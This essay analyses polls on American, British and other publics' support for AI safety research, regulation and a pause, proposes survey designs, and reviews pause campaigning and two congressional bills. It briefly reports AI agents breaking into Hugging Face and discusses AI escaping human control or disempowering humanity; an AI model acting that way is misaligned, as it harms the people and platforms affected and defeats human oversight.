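The best evidence on whether the public wants companies to spend more comes from two polls that Harris conducted for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government. Harris asked whether people agreed that "industry should invest more in AI assurance measures to protect the public" (MITRE, *Harris AI Poll*). Agreement rose from 70% in November 2022 to 81% in July 2023, when Harris surveyed 2,063 adults, according to Axios' *Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks* (2023). Assurance means showing that an AI application does what it should, so it is closer to product testing than to research on controlling future systems. The statement also specifies no amount and gives people no reason to disagree.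 There appears to be no published poll on requiring AI companies to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety.

Support can fall when public money is involved. In a survey of 2,519 Americans, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 61% supported research involving AI but only 47% supported federal funding for it. The questions covered AI research of every kind, so the 14-point gap may not apply to safety research, which might be more popular than AI research in general or less familiar.

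Surveys that ask people to choose priorities can hide support for research. In early 2024, researchers from the University of Queensland and Ready Research asked 1,141 Australians to choose three AI priorities for their government. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* (2024) reports that the top choice was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Other popular choices included safety audits and making companies liable for harm. Research funding isn't among the priorities reported. A list like this makes people choose between goals and the means of reaching them, so those who would support funding research to prevent a catastrophe may choose preventing the catastrophe instead.

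Surveys show that large majorities want AI kept under control and want outsiders to test companies, and that people who know little about government safety institutes lean towards supporting them. It is still unknown whether most Americans support or oppose public funding for alignment research, or whether they prefer such research to halting AI development.

### What people mean by "safe"

Even a poll on "AI safety research" would be hard to interpret, because many people use the word "safety" differently from AI researchers. The best American evidence of this is Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which found that 65% of Americans did not trust AI to be safe and 19% did. The polling firm then asked, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" Its staff used AI to help sort 4,565 written answers by the concern each person expressed most strongly.

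The categories can be regrouped by how much technical safety research might help. This grouping is rough, and other people would sort the categories differently.

| Could technical safety research help? | Concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, if it succeeds | False output (21%), AI becoming autonomous (8%), bias (7%) | 36% |
| Partly | Malicious use (14%), deepfakes and identity fraud (8%), privacy (7%) | 29% |
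| Hardly | Dependence on AI (11%), jobs and the economy (9%), environment (2%), cheating at school (1%) | 23% |
| It depends on lawmakers | Lack of control and regulation (12%) | 12% |

Only 8% mainly feared AI escaping human control, the danger behind most arguments for a halt. (The "control" in the last row mostly means oversight of companies.) But research on making AI do what people intend also applies to the most common complaint, that AI makes things up. More people than the 8% might therefore support it, although many of them might be disappointed if the money went to work on hypothetical superintelligence instead of today's chatbots.

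The 8% also understates how many people worry about losing control, since Civiqs counted each person under one concern. In the Australian survey from January 2026, 10% of respondents named loss of control when asked in their own words for the biggest risk of AI, behind jobs (22%), misinformation (15%) and privacy (15%). But when the Safe AI Campaign's pollsters presented a list of concerns, 68% were very or moderately concerned about AI becoming conscious and surpassing human control. That item still ranked sixteenth out of seventeen, because people were worried about nearly everything on the list.

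Loss of control can also rank first among people's concerns about AI. In the 2024 Australian survey, people were more concerned about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values than about any of 13 other outcomes. That description covers a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as well as a system that escapes its developers' control. The 2018 American survey described only the extreme case, an accident with a critical AI system that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents thought this was one of the least likely of 13 problems, and Zhang and Dafoe suspect that they rated its importance lower for that reason. Privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation ranked highest.

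More recent studies also rank familiar harms first. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., found that of 16 issues, people worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk the least.

Respondents may also care who does the research. Only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, according to Noetel. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 69% of respondents to the 2025 American survey on superhuman AI included researchers at universities and nonprofits, or international bodies, among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. Much technical safety work happens inside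 AI companies, so when a question doesn't say who would do the research, some respondents could support it with universities in mind.

### A better measure

A useful survey would find out whether people want to fund this research at all, and how much it matters to them compared with the alternatives. The first part could be a split-sample question:

*The federal government is considering spending $1 billion a year, about $3 per person, on research at universities and public laboratories. The aim would be [**version A:** to make AI safe] [**version B:** to find ways of keeping very capable AI under human control]. The research might not succeed, and the money could be spent on other public services instead. Do you support or oppose this spending, or are you not sure?*

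Suppose that 62% support version A and 48% support version B. In a sample of 2,000, that 14-point gap would be far too large to be chance, and would show that the broad word "safe" attracts people who don't support the narrower research. An advocate for alignment research should then quote the 48%. If most of the drop in support came from people answering "not sure" instead of "oppose", they more likely didn't understand the research. Similar results for both versions would mean that the vagueness of "safe" doesn't inflate support.

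The second part would give everyone the same task:

*Suppose the government will spend $100 of your taxes on AI. Divide it among these four uses. You may give any of them nothing.*

- *Safety research: finding ways to keep very capable AI under human control.*
- *Enforcing safety rules: checking that companies test their AI before release.*
- *Faster development: helping American companies build more powerful AI sooner.*
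- *Enforcing a stop: checking that nobody builds AI more powerful than today's.*

The order should vary at random. Averages alone would be misleading, as these invented results show:

| Group | Share of sample | Research | Rules | Faster development | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 30% | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Mostly safeguards | 30% | $40 | $50 | $10 | $0 |
| Mostly a stop | 20% | $20 | $10 | $0 | $70 |
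| Mostly speed | 20% | $10 | $10 | $80 | $0 |
| **Average** | | **$25.50** | **$26.50** | **$26.50** | **$21.50** |

Of these people, 70% have clear preferences, although the averages look like those of a public with no strong ones. Everyone gives research at least $10, but everyone outside the even-split group gives more to another use. A support-or-oppose question couldn't show that research would be widely acceptable but rarely a priority.

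People who fund both a stop and research, but not faster development, may want a halt to give researchers more time. Those who fund a stop but not research are more likely to want powerful AI never to be built. Funding both faster development and a stop makes little sense, so people who split the money evenly probably include many who had no opinion or were in a hurry. The pollster should report that group separately.

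The amount of money people assign to a policy is an imperfect measure of how much they prioritize it, because some policies cost less than others. Someone who cares most about halting AI development might give it only $20, assuming that inspectors cost less than laboratories. The pollster could check by asking afterwards which use people would keep if the government could afford only one.

The list also favours safeguards, since research and rules take up two of its four lines. In the example they receive $52 between them. The survey could measure this effect by showing a random half of the sample the two combined on one line. People who split their money evenly would then give that line about $33 instead of $50, which by itself would lower the average from $52 to $47. A much larger fall would mean that the number of lines also influenced other respondents.

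## How firm the support is

Even a well-worded poll records some answers that people would drop after a short conversation. If support for a policy is firm, people should have reasons that fit what the policy would do, and they should still support it after hearing the case against it. They should also give much the same answer months later, whatever they have just read, and care enough to let the issue affect how they vote. Support for safety rules has held up well against counterarguments and over time, but AI ranks low among the issues that decide votes. Nobody appears to have tested support for a halt as thoroughly.

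### Why people want restraint

In September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults from its probability panel about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

About 8 in 10 of the same respondents thought it extremely or very important for government policy to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). At least about 60% (80 + 80 − 100) must therefore have rated both aims that highly. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

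People who fear losing control of AI may support different policies from people who fear losing their jobs to it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the poll, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. The proposed treaty would halt development but leave today's AI in use, so it wouldn't stop companies from using that AI to automate trucks.

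In the same month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% of people worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Campaigners for a halt argue mainly that people could lose control of AI. Fear of misuse is at least as good a reason for safeguards as for a halt, because criminals can already misuse the models that a halt would leave in use. But the question made people choose, and many evidently fear both dangers, since 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The published totals don't show whether the 33% who worried more about autonomous agents are the same people as the 30% who wanted work on powerful systems to stop.

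Campaigners and much of the public share a distrust of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of these companies and 29% had "not so much". That distrust fits a halt or binding rules much better than voluntary promises. But a halt and binding rules both depend on politicians, and AP-NORC found little trust in them either. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could do a good job. People who trust neither companies nor parties may prefer independent testers, the most popular choice when Gallup asked who should check AI systems before release.

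The public's reasoning looks most like the campaigners' when pollsters ask directly about superintelligence. In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". Mousicos reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. These two figures don't show how many voters held both views. Nearly every opponent could expect humans to lose control, or the overlap could be as small as 19% of voters (58 + 61 − 100), which would mean two thirds of opponents had some other reason.

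*From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that extinction was the least mobilising campaign theme. It suggests three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the story and their own lives. The nearer harms that raised concern included lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

Most laws pass with votes from people who want them for different reasons, so mixed support can still matter. But those differences make a coalition fragile once a bill has details. A cap on computing power for training AI could satisfy someone who fears superintelligence but disappoint a truck driver who fears losing work. A tax on employers who replace workers would do the reverse.

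Some people may not have a specific reason. When the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* asked American voters to pick one of four descriptions of AI, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, describes voters who were angry less about any particular use of AI than about a world moving faster and further out of their control. People in that general mood can say "yes" to a pause, a ban or a new regulator, so it is hard to tell which of these would satisfy them.

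### After hearing the other side

In surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, respondents read a briefing on each proposal and judge how convincing they find the arguments for and against it before saying whether they support it. Experts from both sides check that the briefing is accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the program's survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in July and August 2025. The program had asked about the same proposals in March 2024.

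| Proposal | Support in 2024 | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before AI may make decisions that affect people's lives | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure to the government, on request, of how developers trained it | 72% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
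| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against tests and audits convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing. Since 79% went on to support the tests, at least 48% (69 + 79 − 100) accepted the most persuasive objection and supported the tests anyway. Republicans (84%) were about as supportive as Democrats (81%).

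This is stronger evidence than a question asked without arguments, but it covers only part of the dispute. The first three proposals deal with AI that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. Companies could comply with all three and keep building more powerful models. The published results also give only the final level of support and include no comparison group that wasn't given the arguments, so they don't show how many people changed their minds because of the arguments.

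The proposal most like a halt was the weapons treaty. Its opponents argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that countries which gave them up might give their enemies an advantage. Between 60% and 64% found those arguments convincing, yet 74% still wanted the treaty. Support for a ban can survive a good argument about rivals, at least when the ban covers one frightening kind of weapon. People would give up far more under a pause on general AI, including medical and economic benefits they may want, and support for such a pause hasn't been tested in a comparable way.

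### The argument about China

The most common political argument against strict rules is that America would lose its lead to China. Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off in April 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when it might mean giving up the lead. Similarly, in the AP-NORC ratings, far more people gave high importance to human control than to competition with China.

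Other polls suggest that the argument about falling behind is more persuasive against a slowdown than against regulation. Politico's respondents were split over the risk of falling behind in a slowdown, while most of Gallup's wanted both safety rules and an American lead. The argument's effect may also differ by party, because Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to consider competition with China a high priority.

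None of these polls used a split sample to isolate the effect of mentioning China. Zhang and Dafoe ran a related experiment in 2018, in which random groups of Americans read different messages before answering questions about military AI and cooperation with China. Neither a nationalist message nor one about AI's threat to humanity had a detectable effect on their policy preferences. Information about the dangers of an arms race slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI.

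That result is some reason to doubt that a patriotic appeal would eliminate support for restraint. But most respondents in 2018 had never used a chatbot, and the experiment was about weapons spending, so it is weak evidence of how they would now react to an American pause while Chinese companies kept working.

### Safety as one feature among several

Asking people whether safety matters more than innovation encourages a lopsided answer. In a conjoint experiment, researchers instead show people pairs of complete proposals with randomly varied features and estimate how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 14,239 people in seven countries.

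The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from harm by AI or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading about its benefits and risks in each field.

Proposals for safety beat proposals for innovation by 12 percentage points, which means that respondents chose them about 56% of the time and the others about 44%. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. One of the two had to win, so those pairs always average out at 50%. If *p* is the share choosing safety when the purposes differed, then

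0.57 × *p* + 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.56

and *p* is about 0.61. Safety therefore won by roughly 61 to 39 when people had a real choice between the two purposes. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong, or roughly 53 to 47 by the same calculation.

A 61–39 result is much closer than the 81% to 14% that Quinnipiac found when it asked Americans directly about safety and innovation. Some of the difference comes from including other countries, and some from respondents who clicked at random, which pulled the result towards an even split. If a quarter of the choices were random, the rest favoured safety by about 64 to 36. Lundgren and Tallberg's findings also held among people who passed a demanding attention check. People do prefer safety, but that preference is easier to outweigh than answers to the direct question suggest.

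None of the proposals would have stopped AI development, so the experiment can't measure support for a halt. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that people approved of almost any regulation they saw.

In the study, respondents who knew more about AI supported regulation more, so better information probably wouldn't eliminate that support. The preference for safety was strongest among people who considered AI risky and unpredictable and expected it to affect them personally. Left–right ideology made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where accidents have changed opinion sharply, and expect views to change as people gain experience with AI. A serious accident could strengthen the demand for restraint, while several years of useful AI without one could weaken it.

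### What messages change

Critics of extinction warnings often say that such warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias. If so, campaigners for a halt could lose people who support restraint because of those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities.

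Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, so campaigners can apparently talk about extinction without distracting people from issues such as jobs or bias.

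The experiments measured concern rather than support for a policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also can't show whether extinction warnings distract institutions. A government might move research money or regulators' time from present harms to future ones even if the public's priorities stayed the same.

The choice of messenger and evidence seems to matter too. Engagious (2026), a research firm, ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they react to a message as they hear it. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, in August 2026, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing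 AI models, and the new version persuaded people far more.

That makes sense, since three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in AI company leaders. But the test wasn't a randomised comparison of the two arguments. Engagious rewrote its messages between rounds while the full story of the break-in was coming out, so the news may have changed how people responded. Someone persuaded that a danger is real could also want either to stop development or to regulate it.

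No published randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare messages for a pause with messages for safeguards. Safe to Say, an anonymous newsletter of advice for AI campaigners, says that changing "ban" to "standards" moved support by 9 to 20 points in a study of 60,000 people. This claim is worth following up, but it is not firm enough to rely on. Even if the figure is right, a ban and a standard are different policies, so much of the shift could reflect which policy people prefer rather than how they react to a word.

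A proper experiment would measure support for both a pause and safeguards in every group, including one that saw no message. A message for a pause might raise support for safeguards by making them look moderate, and measuring only support for a pause would miss this. Experiments on other movements look for this "radical flank" effect. The researchers should also survey people again some weeks later, because many changes of opinion fade once people return to their usual news.

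### Whether the answers last

Support for safety rules has been steady for as long as the Maryland program has measured it. Support for the three rules on decision-making AI moved by no more than two points between 2024 and 2025, even though the White House came out against regulating AI during that time. But support for the weapons treaty fell seven points, probably more than chance would produce. General attitudes toward AI have also been stable. In September 2026, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March despite a summer of alarming incidents.

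Concern about the pace of AI seems to have grown since 2023, but by less than the 15-point difference between two polls. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% thought AI development was too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's 2026 poll. But 19% of AIMS respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was about 60% in 2023 (49/81.5) and 65% in 2026 (64/99). Most of the apparent increase therefore occurred because fewer people said they were unsure, either because they had made up their minds or because AP-NORC gave them less encouragement to say they hadn't.

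Total support can stay the same even when many people change their minds. Suppose that 60 of 100 people support a pause in one year and 60 support it in the next. They could be the same 60 people, or 20 supporters could have become opponents while 20 opponents became supporters, in which case only 40 people supported it both times. Pollsters have to question the same people repeatedly to find out how many of those who support a halt in one poll would do so again in the next.

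### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

People can hold a firm view on a subject they rarely think about. In September 2026, a new organisation commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Its founder, Alex Bores, is a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half of the voters said that AI was moving too fast, but *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. That low ranking is more credible because it was inconvenient for the organisation that commissioned the poll.

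On October 30, days before the midterm elections, Mousicos suggested that the fears found in the Bryson Gillette poll could influence the vote. That poll measured what voters thought of superintelligence, not whether it would affect their choice of candidate. Several other pollsters did ask about the effect on votes, mostly in relation to data centres. Their results, reported by Lundry (2026) in *Data Center Doldrums* and by Mills, range from 1% to 57%.

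| Pollster | What people said about their vote | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, asked directly how much | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced it "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, asked first whether they did at all | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced it | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
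| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove it | 1% |

The two TrueDot figures on influence come from a split-sample experiment with 1,952 registered voters. The firm asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked the follow-up question only if they said yes. The direct wording assumed some influence, which made it easy for people to claim they had been influenced. Giving people an easy way to say "no" reduced the figure by 24 points, far more than chance could explain. OpenAI paid for the survey and might have welcomed a low number, but the experiment produced the highest figure in the table as well as one of the lower ones.

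A large sample can't by itself show whether a voter who calls an issue "crucial" would have voted differently without it. The AP Voter Poll has this limit even though chance error in its national results is tiny. It surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

AI and data centres rank below some other issues in polls. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters called them a crucial or major factor, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. When TrueDot asked what Washington should make a priority in 2027, 10% picked data centres and 38% picked the economy.

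Voters can want politicians to act on AI even when it is a low priority for them. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said in a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove votes. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres in the same group as health insurers and drug companies. Politicians can therefore expect approval for supporting AI rules, but may not lose many votes by ignoring the subject.

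Another explanation for AI's weak influence on votes is that voters can act on an issue only if the candidates differ on it, and 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI. Someone who cares a lot about AI but sees no difference between the candidates will sensibly vote based on other issues.

### What the midterms showed

The election included direct votes on data centres but none on halting AI. Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Mills counted 40 wins in 41 measures. The one loss in both counts was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review of large projects.

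Strict ballot measures did better than mild ones. On average, the restrictive side won 78% of the vote on blanket bans and 74% on moratoriums, but only 51% on procedural rules that didn't mention data centres. These results don't necessarily contradict the AI Policy Institute's June survey, in which more people chose a data centre with AI guardrails than a local ban. No ballot offered that choice, and voters can't tell from a rule about zoning or public hearings what it will prevent. The measures also went to the ballot in places where somebody already objected to a project, so the results don't represent the country.

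Opposition to data centres also depends on how close they would be. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters were evenly divided, 40% to 40%, on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. People who mainly wanted to stop AI would have little reason to care where data centres are built.

Voters' stated reasons confirm that AI was a minor part of their opposition to data centres. In the TrueDot survey, 23% said their main worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, while 15% named harm from AI itself. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 to explain their views in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. Campaigners who cite the ballot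 results as votes for an AI pause are therefore counting many people who wanted lower bills or a quieter neighbourhood.

The candidates' results are harder to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned for tough limits on data centres. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that groups backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, after spending $74.7 million on the losing side. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so these candidates might have won without mentioning data centres.

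Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centres did matter in the election, but reports that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republican candidates also turning against data centres, which left Democrats little to gain by attacking them. That is possible, but Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

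The exit polls give the clearest sign of how much the issue mattered to voters. In the CBS News poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. For most of them, opposition to a local data centre wasn't enough to change their vote. A halt to AI development is a more distant question, and there is little reason to expect that it changed more of their votes.

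### Britain and other countries

British opinion appears at least as cautious as American opinion. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, Britain ranked in the top three countries both for support for regulating AI and for preferring safety over innovation. The 2,029 British respondents also preferred rules written by governments and applied internationally. This fits the 2023 surveys, in which Britons were more likely than Americans to support an international institute for testing AI.

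| Country | Safety or innovation | Rules by governments or companies | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
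| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

The Chinese result on safety leaned the same way as the others, but a lean that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if people had no preference. China was also among the countries where the most people agreed that AI needs regulation. People can evidently want regulation without wanting caution, since a government can also regulate to help its industry grow.

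The last column shows that the United States and China were the only two countries where people didn't favour international rules. That is awkward for supporters of an international halt, which would depend above all on those two countries. But the question was about AI in workplaces, policing and war, and people might feel differently about a treaty on superintelligence, especially if they expected a rival to race ahead without one.

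*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed relationships between survey answers in the European Union and found that people's views on whether current EU rules were adequate were among the best predictors of support for legal requirements. This can't prove that those views cause the support. But if people support regulation because they think the existing rules are too weak, their demand for more could fall once a government acts, even if they remain just as worried about AI.

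These international studies are about regulation. They don't show whether people in Britain would choose a halt over safeguards, or whether either would affect how they vote. The closest evidence from outside the United States is Australians' support for a ten-year delay.

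## Campaigning for a pause or a ban

Many Americans would accept a halt to AI development, but few base their vote on the issue. Campaigners for a pause or a ban therefore mostly organise people who already agree, so that politicians start to hear from them.

### From a slogan to a law

Holly Elmore, a former animal-welfare campaigner who now heads PauseAI US, made the founding case for this strategy in 2023. She proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on frontier models until developers could proceed safely.

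The campaign's demand, "pause AI", is short enough to fit on a placard. Elmore thought that "align AI" needed too much explaining and that "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, whereas "pause AI" was hard to misread in a harmful way. She was probably too optimistic about "pause AI", since a pause can be voluntary or compulsory and can last six months or for ever.

Supporters also pressure politicians through letters, meetings and protests. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay by a PauseAI member, says that five to ten personal letters could change a legislator's position on a new issue, though this estimate is anecdotal and comes from personal interviews. Politicians may hear very little about AI from voters. When one Australian volunteer first met a politician's adviser, the adviser claimed that no constituent had ever raised the subject.

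Enough pressure should shift the Overton window, the range of views that politicians can express without looking foolish. If some legislators openly propose a halt, strict testing rules start to look moderate. Elmore also wanted to shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their systems were safe before building them.

The final step is a law or a treaty. Elmore thought campaigners could leave the details to legislators. She also thought the effort could be worthwhile even without a pause, because ordinary regulation also slows an industry. Her example was American environmental reviews, which take federal agencies 3.4 years on average.

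She borrowed the division of labour from animal welfare, where some groups protest against companies and others negotiate with them. A meat producer has more reason to sign a pledge with a cooperative charity if a more confrontational one might target it next. *Go mobilize* examines the protests against genetically modified crops as a possible precedent. It concedes that European governments could restrict those crops without an international treaty, which a lasting halt to AI may need. It argues that the comparison works best for a temporary moratorium imposed by the United States alone.

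### Whether asking for less is dishonest

Many people who would like AI development to stop ask for something milder because they think a stop is politically impossible. Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt, call this lying if it predictably misleads the public about what those people believe. They also think it is bad strategy, because when researchers who privately favour a stop publicly praise companies' voluntary safety policies, politicians conclude that hardly anyone serious wants a stop, and people who openly call for one look like cranks.

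Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Some supporters of these policies presented them as a sensible middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe replied that a moratorium looked extreme only because so many of its supporters kept quiet.

One reader objected that asking for your second choice isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Another suggested that many of the accused might not believe development should stop. That is a serious problem for the accusation, because outsiders can rarely tell a hidden opinion from a real disagreement.

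The minimum-wage test seems about right. An advocate can propose rules on testing and, if asked, admit to preferring a halt. But an advocate who tells a senator the rules would be enough, while believing they wouldn't be, misleads the senator on the most important point.

The same standard applies to campaigners for a pause. *Explaining the Joke* criticises the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for presenting a shutdown as a way to buy time instead of a lasting arrangement. Campaigners who want a lasting arrangement but ask for a "pause" are also asking for less than they want. That could mislead the 34% of Americans who would allow superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe.

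### Protests, lobbying and signatures

PauseAI began in 2023 as a chat server run by its founder, Joep Meindertsma. A handful of people came to its first protest that May. In February 2026 about 300 people joined a London march that PauseAI organised with other groups and called the largest AI safety protest so far. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 in total. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

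In 2026 PauseAI US held a conference in Washington called PauseCon. Volunteers came from as far away as Alaska, made signs, took a lobbying workshop and protested in front of the Capitol. The organisers arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty people and gave them three requests:

- support a treaty, above all between the United States and China, to halt frontier AI development
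- say publicly that AI could cause human extinction
- as a compromise, support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal

The third request shows that these campaigners accept some measures short of a halt. They also told volunteers that they cautiously supported some technical safety work, although they wouldn't work with the AI companies.

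It is hard to know what the meetings achieved. A sympathetic participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought they made progress, but noted that congressional staff are paid to make visitors feel heard. Few passers-by stopped at the protest. Its main effect was probably on the protesters, who got to know one another and left with contacts to follow up.

Recruiting is easier than lobbying, partly because people join for so many reasons. One organiser at PauseCon described strangers who walked up to a stall, asked whether it was for or against AI and signed the petition as soon as they heard "against". A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much more about other complaints than about extinction. The group still focuses on extinction when it lobbies politicians, which means that many members are supporting an argument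 that isn't their main concern.

The Future of Life Institute has relied more on signatures, which it gathered for its 2023 letter and its 2025 statement. Famous names make a position respectable, which a small protest can't do. But signing takes little effort, and legislators can't tell how many signatories would do anything more. PauseAI's leaders describe such lists as the top layer of a movement and say they are trying to build the layer underneath.

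No leading laboratory adopted the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. Three years later, though, both documents appeared in the opening of a bill in Congress.

### Two bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law to keep companies from releasing harmful products. That law would have to protect privacy, civil rights, workers' wellbeing and "the future of humanity".

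The moratorium would give companies that want to build data centres a reason to accept a safety law. It also connects a distant worry about superintelligence to data centres, which voters already dislike. The bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, to discourage companies from moving abroad. But companies could keep training new models in existing data centres, and a weak safety law might be enough to end the moratorium.

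The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that September, deals with AI systems directly. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

The ban covers more than its name suggests, because it includes AI that is only as good as a human, which most definitions of superintelligence exclude. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the US government.

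That difference matters for anyone who cites polls in favour of the bill. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, far fewer people wanted to rule out AI that matches skilled experts than wanted to rule out superhuman AI. The bill might also apply to products already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president thought the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

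The pause is milder than many campaigners want. It would end once a new federal regulator was operating and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Nobody would first have to show that the next generation of AI was controllable, although the regulator could presumably require that.

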